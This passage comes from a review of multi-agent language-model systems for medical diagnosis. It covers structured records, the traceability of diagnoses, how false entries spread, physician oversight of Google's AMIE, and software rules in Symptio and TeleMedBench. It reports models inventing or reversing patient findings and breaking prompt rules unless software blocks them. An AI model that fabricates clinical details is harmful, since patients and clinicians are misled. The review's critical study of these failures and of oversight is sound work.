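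Chen and colleagues don't report diagnostic accuracy for any of the four versions. MDAgents combined good notes with poor diagnoses, so the drop in rubric scores doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell too.

### No direct test of anchoring

Chen and colleagues conclude that Aegle "effectively mitigates the cognitive biases and premature closure" of single models, but none of their experiments measures either. They didn't reorder a patient's findings or insert a misleading one, as Feng and colleagues did to test EVD-Harness, and they didn't count diagnoses made before the evidence supported them. Aegle's higher accuracy doesn't establish their conclusion, because longer interviews or more computation could also explain it.

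Chen and colleagues' detailed case study doesn't show whether a structured record improves diagnosis either, because it concerns the man whose prostate cancer was already confirmed. It compares how thoroughly the systems documented his case, by counting how many of 13 details each recorded. Aegle recorded all 13, MedAgents 11, each of the single-model methods 10 and MDAgents 9. One of the 13 is a prostate symptom score that only Aegle's note mentioned. The hospital note printed in the paper doesn't contain that score, so it may have come from a fuller case file or the model may have invented it.

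### Structure when the case is already complete

*Inter-Agent Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Medical Diagnosis* (Shao, Shao and Zhang, 2026) tested structured sharing more carefully. It ran each of 297 cases from three datasets on three language models under 11 conditions. One condition used a single agent, and four used a team of agents that shared information in different ways, such as passing on everything in a structured form, adding their reasoning to it, or sharing only selected fields. The other six removed some of the agents' roles. Two physicians, who didn't know which model or condition had produced a diagnosis, judged whether it was clinically equivalent to the correct one, and a third settled disagreements.

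Complete structured sharing was the most accurate form of teamwork, at 60.47%, but the single agent scored 59.36%. None of the four forms brought a statistically supported gain in accuracy, or in how often the right disease was among the top three. Adding the agents' reasoning used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than structured sharing alone. Sharing only selected fields led one agent to report more conflicting evidence and gaps in coverage, but the final diagnoses did not improve. Pointing out a gap may help little when nobody can ask the patient about it.

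With 297 cases, the study could easily have missed a true gain of two or three points, so it doesn't prove that structured sharing is useless. It also compares structured teamwork with a single agent rather than with a team that talks freely.

The agents never interviewed anyone, which is a bigger limitation for this question. In Aegle, the aggregator updates the record before speaking to the patient, so the record is supposed to influence the next question. For the man with burning in his chest, a good record might lead an agent to notice that nobody has asked about exertion. A complete case file would already state that the pain starts on the hill, so a single agent could read it and suspect angina without help. An offline test like this one therefore leaves out the situation where a structured record can help most, and it gives agents no opportunity to stop asking too soon. Shao and colleagues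 call for tests in interactive settings before anyone extends their findings beyond complete cases.

*MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses structure in an even simpler way. A language model rewrites a narrative case report in SOAP format and marks the Assessment and Plan sections as absent, because the report contains no diagnosis or treatment plan. A second call to the model then lists possible diseases from the structured version. That version resembles Aegle's record when Aegle freezes its evidence, with full findings and an empty diagnosis section.

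The test used 300 published cases and DeepSeek-R1. "Seen" diseases also appear in a database of 13,092 other cases, and "unseen" ones do not.

| | Original report | SOAP version |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Right disease in top five | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| Ranked first, seen diseases | 45.9% | 46.8% |
| Ranked first, unseen diseases | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| In top five, seen diseases | 52.0% | 57.2% |
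| In top five, unseen diseases | 36.6% | 36.7% |

The gain of 1.9 points in first-ranked diagnoses amounts to about six cases, which could well be chance. The gain in the top five is larger, but it appears only for the seen diseases. The SOAP step doesn't consult the database, so "seen" probably just means that a disease is more common in published reports. Rewriting the case may have helped the model recall familiar diseases, or the second prompt may have encouraged it to write longer lists.

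Searching the web instead raised first-ranked accuracy to 41.6% and top-five accuracy to 55.3%. As in EVD-Harness, outside knowledge improved accuracy more than arranging the evidence did.

### When agents must request the evidence

One study, *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tests a structured record while agents are still gathering evidence. GPT-5.1 agents started with the symptoms and physical examination findings for 138 difficult published cases and had to request everything else. A physician agent coordinated three specialists in laboratory tests, pathology and imaging.

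The system's record contains diagnoses from the start, in a graph that links each finding to the diagnoses it supports or refutes and gives each diagnosis a confidence score. A set of rules, called a state machine, controls when the agents may move from a broad diagnosis to a more specific one. They may do so only when the leading diagnosis is ahead of its nearest rival by a set margin and has a minimum number of supporting findings. If new evidence makes a rival more likely than the leading diagnosis, the system discards the specific diagnoses built on the old one and backtracks.

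| Version | Exact diagnosis | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31.88% | $0.12 |
| Structured text instead of the graph | 18.12% | $0.15 |
| No graph | 12.32% | $0.12 |
| No rules for moving on or going back | 12.32% | $0.17 |
| One agent with step-by-step prompting | 21.01% | $0.03 |

The structured text listed hypotheses and evidence, and recorded whether each hypothesis was supported or refuted. It did eight cases better than no graph, but worse than a single agent without such a record. Only the complete combination of graph and rules clearly beat ordinary prompting. This suggests that headings alone do little to improve accuracy, and that a record becomes useful when it helps agents compare diagnoses and revise their approach.

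The comparison with the single agent isn't quite fair, since it could request only five pieces of evidence, while each of the three specialists could request three. Raising the thresholds for moving on beyond a moderate level also made the system give broad diagnoses that were relevant but not exact.

Luo and colleagues' record showed diagnoses before the evidence was complete, and it improved on the alternatives. Their results therefore don't support hiding diagnoses until then. But they never tested the full system with diagnoses hidden, so the results can't establish that hiding them would have been worse.

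Structure has a clearer benefit elsewhere in medicine. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that plans lung cancer treatment. A language model reads the patient's record, a program follows the treatment guideline, and the model writes the plan. The researchers had the model either describe the patient in free text or fill in fixed fields, and left the program and the plan-writing step unchanged. They ran this comparison twice, once with the model working out the cancer's stage and once with rules doing so.

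| How the system worked out the stage | Free text | Fixed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 46.2 | 55.9 |
| Rules | 48.9 | 57.6 |

The scores measure agreement with reference treatment plans. Fixed fields added about nine points either way. This is good evidence that structure can help with all else equal. But the next step in this system is a program that needs exact values, whereas a language model can read a paragraph nearly as easily as a form. The patients also already had a diagnosis, and the system ran on a small, seven-billion-parameter model.

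A structured memory may also help agents coordinate. In *ClinicalAgents* (2026), adding one to a fixed five-stage process most improved referral to the right specialty, raising accuracy by 11.5%. The memory combined a working record of the current case with a store of past experience, so the gain can't be attributed to the record alone.

### What a fair comparison would need

No study has yet compared free dialogue with a structured record while keeping the model, agents, questions and computing budget the same. Sanghvi and colleagues came close in MeDxAgent when they compared a paragraph summary with a structured one, but both were summaries for the diagnosing agent, not a record that several agents worked on together.

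A fair test would have at least four versions of one system.

| Version | What the agents share | When they may write a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Everything the patient and agents have said | At any time |
| Summary | A running summary without headings | At any time |
| Open record | Separate evidence and diagnosis sections | At any time |
| Locked record | The same two sections | After the questioning ends |

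Comparing the dialogue with the summary would show the effect of condensing the conversation. Comparing the summary with the open record would show what the headings add, provided both contained the same information and were about the same length. The open and locked records differ only in the lock, so comparing them would show the effect of delaying the diagnosis. The experimenters could then repeat all four versions with a single agent to test whether the team matters.

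An experiment comparing a structured record with free dialogue needs two stages, because a record may improve diagnosis by prompting better questions, and that benefit disappears if the questions are fixed. In the first stage, every version of the system would receive the same finished interviews, one answer at a time, so that any difference came from how the agents used the evidence. In the second, each version would conduct its own interviews with the same limit on the number of questions.

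The computing budget matters because teams of agents use far more computation. If each of Aegle's agents makes one call to the model per turn, an average interview takes about 35 calls, compared with about six for step-by-step prompting. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and teams with equal reasoning budgets on questions that require several linked steps. Single agents matched or outperformed the teams, which suggests that extra computation explains many of the reported advantages of multi-agent systems. The paper's theory allows an exception when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. A long interview could be such a case, and a short, well-organised record might then help one agent as much as several.

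An advantage can also shrink when the baseline gets more steps. In STAGE-Med, three agents with assigned areas led three unrestricted agents by 2.9 points when the unrestricted agents had six steps each, but by only 0.4 when Li and colleagues gave them 24. Assigning areas had mainly saved steps. The complete system still led by 5.6 points, so extra steps do not erase every advantage. A structured record could likewise just help agents reach the same diagnosis in fewer steps, which researchers could check by comparing it with free dialogue at several step limits.

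The scoring should not reward any version for its format. Physicians could judge a plain list of diagnoses without seeing the notes, as in Shao and colleagues' study. To measure premature commitment, the experimenters would record each version's leading diagnosis after every answer. In the locked version, they would have to ask for it privately and keep it from the other agents. They would also move a misleading finding from the start of the case to the end and count how many diagnoses changed.

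ClinicalBench, with 1,500 cases, is large enough for such a test. If one version was right and another wrong in a fifth of the cases, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of three percentage points or slightly more. If the locked record did better in both stages, that would mean agents use the same evidence better when they postpone the diagnosis. If it did better only in the live interviews, the benefit would come from the questions it prompted. If the open record did just as well in those interviews, designers could drop the lock.

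## Does a structured record make diagnoses traceable and agents controllable?

A structured record can show where a finding came from and which findings an agent cites for its diagnosis, but it can't prove that those findings led to the diagnosis. Software can also stop agents from acting out of turn, but it is much worse at spotting false entries, because they can be correctly formatted. Some systems therefore rely on a physician to check the record. In the most detailed study of this arrangement, the physicians' edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses.

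### Three levels of traceability

The simplest way to make diagnoses traceable is to keep findings and opinions in separate sections, as a SOAP note does. A record can go further by storing each finding with its source, such as the patient's own words, and by linking each conclusion to particular findings. The table applies these levels to the man with burning in his chest.

| Level | Example | What a reader can check |
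|---|---|---|
| Separate sections | "Worse on exertion" under Subjective, "angina" under Assessment | Whether the writer meant a statement as a finding or an opinion |
| Findings with sources | "Worse on exertion", stored with "it starts on the hill" | Whether the entry matches what the patient said |
| Linked conclusions | "Angina", citing the entry about exertion | Whether the finding supports the diagnosis |

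Aegle divides the record into eight fields. EVD-Harness also links conclusions to findings, because its witness must quote numbered entries before the system releases a diagnosis.

### DentAgent's evidence blackboard

*DentAgent* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dental system that stores every finding with its source. The system answers questions using text, X-rays, photographs and 3D scans of the teeth. An orchestrator identifies the pieces of evidence a question requires, called targets, and assigns them to five specialist agents, each responsible for one kind of data. The specialists have 33 software tools between them, and each can use up to three at a time.

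The system converts each specialist's findings into a record with a standard set of parts. In this invented example, two specialists have examined the same tooth.

| Part of the record | X-ray agent | Photograph agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Decay in the lower left first molar | Decay in the lower left first molar |
| Finding | Dark area on the side of the tooth | No visible cavity |
| Location | Between the first and second molars | Chewing surface |
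| Tool | Decay detector for X-rays | Decay detector for photographs |
| Quality | Good | Slightly blurred |
| Limitations | Neighbouring teeth overlap | Doesn't show the sides of the tooth |

The blackboard links records that concern the same target and labels them as supporting, complementary, redundant or conflicting. It would link the X-ray and the photograph as conflicting and keep both. The system then considers how direct and reliable each record's evidence about the target is, rather than taking a majority vote. It could reasonably give the X-ray more weight, since the photograph doesn't show where the decay might be. If neither record deserves more weight, the disagreement stays on the blackboard.

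The "redundant" label helps prevent a repeated observation from being mistaken for new evidence. In Newman-Toker's case of the misdiagnosed brain tumour, a provisional diagnosis came to seem certain as it passed through the chart. A record that marks repeats would make this shift easier to notice.

The blackboard also tracks whether each target is covered, partially covered, conflicting or uncovered. The evidence needed to cover a target depends on the question. The dark area on the X-ray might be enough to report decay, but not its depth. After each round, the orchestrator judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, sends specialists to fill the gaps, for up to 15 rounds. This comes closer to checking sufficiency than counting filled fields does, although a language model still makes the judgement.

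A separate agent, which can't change the blackboard, then writes the answer. A reader can trace the answer to its target, and the target to all the records about it. However, Meng and colleagues don't describe a rule requiring the answer to name the records it relied on, so the link between conclusions and findings is looser than in EVD-Harness.

Two ablations tested the system on 578 questions about panoramic X-rays, with Qwen3.5-9B as the underlying model. The model scored about 31 out of 100 when it answered directly. A single round with the specialists and their tools raised the score to 48.4, and repeated rounds raised it to 52.8. The single round added image-analysis tools as well as the blackboard, so the blackboard's share of the first gain is unknown. The smaller gain from repeated rounds suggests that going back to fill gaps and resolve conflicts helps somewhat.

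DentAgent did better than senior dental specialists on questions where several conditions could be present, with a hit rate of 76.6% compared with their 59.3%. It did worse on questions with a single answer, getting 72.6% right compared with their 81.4%. Meng and colleagues scored only the final answers in these tests, so the results don't establish that the records were accurate or that a reader could use them to find a mistake.

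### Did the cited finding cause the conclusion?

A citation alone doesn't show that an entry led to the diagnosis, because an agent can choose a diagnosis first and look for a supporting entry afterwards. Deleting the entry and rerunning the diagnosis is a better test, but models also change their answers for irrelevant reasons, as they did in MedEVM when only the letters of the candidate diagnoses changed. An experimenter would therefore have to run the diagnosis many times both with and without the entry, and check whether deleting it changed the diagnosis more often than rerunning alone did.

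An unchanged diagnosis can also mislead. If the man with chest pain mentioned both the hill and a flight of stairs, deleting the mention of the hill might not change the diagnosis, even though the agent had relied on exertion. DentAgent's links would help an experimenter delete every record that supports or repeats the same observation. Meng and colleagues did not run such a test.

### How one false entry spreads

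An agent that sees only a structured record can't reread the patient's answers when it doubts a claim, as it could in free dialogue, so it has to trust whoever filled in the record. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way, Symptio, which takes a patient's history in the waiting room. One agent interviews the patient and fills in a structured record, and a second turns that record into a medical note for the physician. Neither makes a diagnosis. Because the second agent doesn't work from the conversation, it can't tell when the record misstates what the patient said. It also rewrites everyday language in medical terms, which can make a mistake look more authoritative.

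Symptio's histories fully matched the reference version in 87 of 100 simulated cases. The system correctly captured 98.5% of the 2,400 items in the reference versions, but all 58 errors were in the other 13 cases, an average of more than four per case.

More than half of the errors were omissions of findings such as a pain score of 8 out of 10 or a temperature of 38.1 °C. Another 18 errors added unsupported findings, such as pain spreading to the back that no patient had reported. In three cases the system reversed a finding. For example, one patient said they had no fever, but the history recorded a low-grade fever. Zaitseva and colleagues rated 28 errors as medium severity and none as high. The same team wrote the cases and reviewed the outputs, without independent clinical validation.

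A system that went on to diagnose the patient would pass the false fever to every specialist agent. Several might then suggest an infection, and their agreement would look like confirmation even though it rested on one entry. The entry would also pass an exact-match citation check, but a reader could at least catch the contradiction if the patient's answer were stored next to it.

A shared record makes an error easier to correct once somebody finds it. The false fever might appear in a dozen messages in a conversation, but in a record it can be corrected in one place. The agents would still need to reconsider any diagnosis they had based on the fever.

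### A physician as the final check

Google's AMIE with guardrails (g-AMIE) interviews the patient but leaves the diagnosis to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested it in 2025. During the interview, g-AMIE's prompt forbids individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A guardrail agent checks each reply and can revise it up to three times.

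The interview has three phases. The system first takes a general history. It then draws up a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. The guardrail therefore controls what the patient is told but does not stop the system from settling on a diagnosis too early.

After the interview, another agent writes the sections of the SOAP note in order and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit the note and message, which appear beside the full transcript. The patient receives the diagnosis only if the physician approves the message. Otherwise, the physician asks for a follow-up consultation.

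*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* compared g-AMIE with a group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants in 60 scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each group. The clinicians followed the same rule about advice as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

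| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as scored by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

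g-AMIE followed the rule about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Raters found no interview in which it definitely gave advice, but the line is hard to draw. Only one rater judged each interview, and when three raters labelled earlier conversations, their agreement was 80%. The comparison also favours g-AMIE, because it was built for this workflow, while the clinicians had no training in it and normally interview patients in person.

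#### What the physicians' edits achieved

The overseeing physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Independent raters thought that 43.3% of the messages to patients had not been edited appropriately. The set-up may have contributed to these results, because the physicians had no special training in reviewing these cases and couldn't contact the patient directly to clear up a doubt. They and the raters may also have disagreed about what a good note should contain.

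The overseeing physicians were better at fixing factual errors, and a qualitative review found that they consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. The rate of these confabulations was 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the early-career physicians.

One of these errors is also relevant to whether a cited finding affects a conclusion. g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then justified ranking cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, as less likely. The missing symptom seems to have affected the assessment, but this is a single case, and the study doesn't report rerunning it with the symptom restored.

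#### The cost in clinician time

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. The saving is plausible because g-AMIE conducts the whole interview, but the two times were measured in different experiments. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews afterwards, the physicians described the editing as mentally demanding.

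When an AI only drafts a document and a physician must approve it, the physician may save no time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed drafts for 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own writing. They saved no time because they remained responsible for the content and had to check all of it. A record that links each statement to its source could speed up that checking, but the pilot did not test this.

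### AMIE in a clinic

Later work tested AMIE with real patients under a different kind of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their clinician.

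A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop a chat. The physician then talked to the patient and corrected any errors, and the treating clinician received the transcript and a summary. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis, as determined from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit.

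Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', although the clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison is hard to interpret because the clinicians received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, so the lack of emergency stops doesn't mean the chats were free of errors. Live supervision also takes at least as long as the chat itself. Because the study relied on it, the results don't establish that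 g-AMIE's less time-consuming arrangement, in which a physician reviews the case later, would be safe in a clinic.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Most safeguards against false entries are sensible features that nobody has tested separately in these systems.

| Safeguard | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original words | g-AMIE shows the physician the full transcript | Physicians corrected invented details, but no group worked without the transcript |
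| Asking the patient to confirm a summary | Both versions of AMIE | No separate test |
| Keeping conflicting findings apart | DentAgent | No separate test |
| Logging information for audits | Symptio | No separate test |
| Letting a physician edit the note | g-AMIE | Edits fixed factual errors but did not reliably improve diagnoses |

Correcting a finding should also update the conclusions that depend on it. If a physician changes "low-grade fever" to "no fever", a diagnosis based on the fever should become less likely. The physicians in the g-AMIE study edited the sections by hand, and the study didn't test whether correcting a finding would change the system's diagnosis. This would be easier to test if the record linked each conclusion to the entries that support it, because the software could then find every conclusion based on the corrected entry.

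### Rules in prompts and rules in software

A model may break a rule stated in its prompt unless software blocks the action. In Srivastava and colleagues' checklist experiment, the nurse agent covered far more topics when a program could stop it from finishing early.

Symptio similarly uses software to check changes to the record. After each reply from the patient, the interviewing agent proposes an update, and the program checks that it has the expected fields, data types and values. If the update fails, the program keeps the last valid record and gives the agent up to two chances to correct the update before flagging the case for a person to review. The interview ends only when every relevant field has been resolved. The record then passes to the note-writing agent, and the interview cannot resume.

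These checks control the form of an entry and the order of work. They can't detect a falsely recorded fever, because it is a permitted value in the correct field. Zaitseva and colleagues didn't compare Symptio with a version that relied on prompts alone, so their results don't show how many errors the checks prevented.

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work under such rules in simulated online consultations. The doctor agent questions a simulated patient and uses software tools to open documents, order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange follow-up. To correct an active order, it must cancel the order and issue a new one. After the conversation ends, the agent can only write a clinical note and close the case, and the software blocks closure without a valid, up-to-date note.

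The benchmark scores clinical decisions, communication with the patient, and the use of tools and records. An agent passes a case only if it passes all three parts. The note's format is part of the score for tools and records. The table gives pass rates for four of the models on the 579 public cases, with images where available.

| Model | Clinical decisions | Communication | Tools and records | Note format | All three parts |
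|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 30.2% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 94% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 33.5% | 87.1% | 67.0% | 86% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 41.7% | 78.2% | 12.6% | 17% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (high) | 43.1% | 36.9% | 4.6% | 15% | 0.4% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate in the main comparison but failed more than three-quarters of cases. MiniMax made the best clinical decisions but was among the worst at using tools and records, so good medical judgement evidently doesn't make an agent easy to control. The overall rates are low partly because the standard is strict. For example, an agent that makes a sound diagnosis still fails the case if its follow-up plan is inadequate.

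Requiring a note does not ensure that it is structured correctly. Claude Opus 5 completed 97% of its cases without a tool error, but only 17% of its notes had the right kind of content in the right fields and in the right format. The software accepted many notes that a later audit by a language model rejected. A doctor might still understand a note with misplaced content, but another agent could mistake an opinion in the findings section for evidence.

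The software also doesn't check for allergies or dangerous drug combinations. It would accept a correctly formatted prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to, and the mistake could be caught only later, during scoring.

TeleMedBench's closing rule comes too late to prevent a premature diagnosis, because by the time the agent writes the note, it can no longer question the patient or change an order. To affect the diagnosis, the software would have to require an up-to-date evidence section while the agent could still question the patient.
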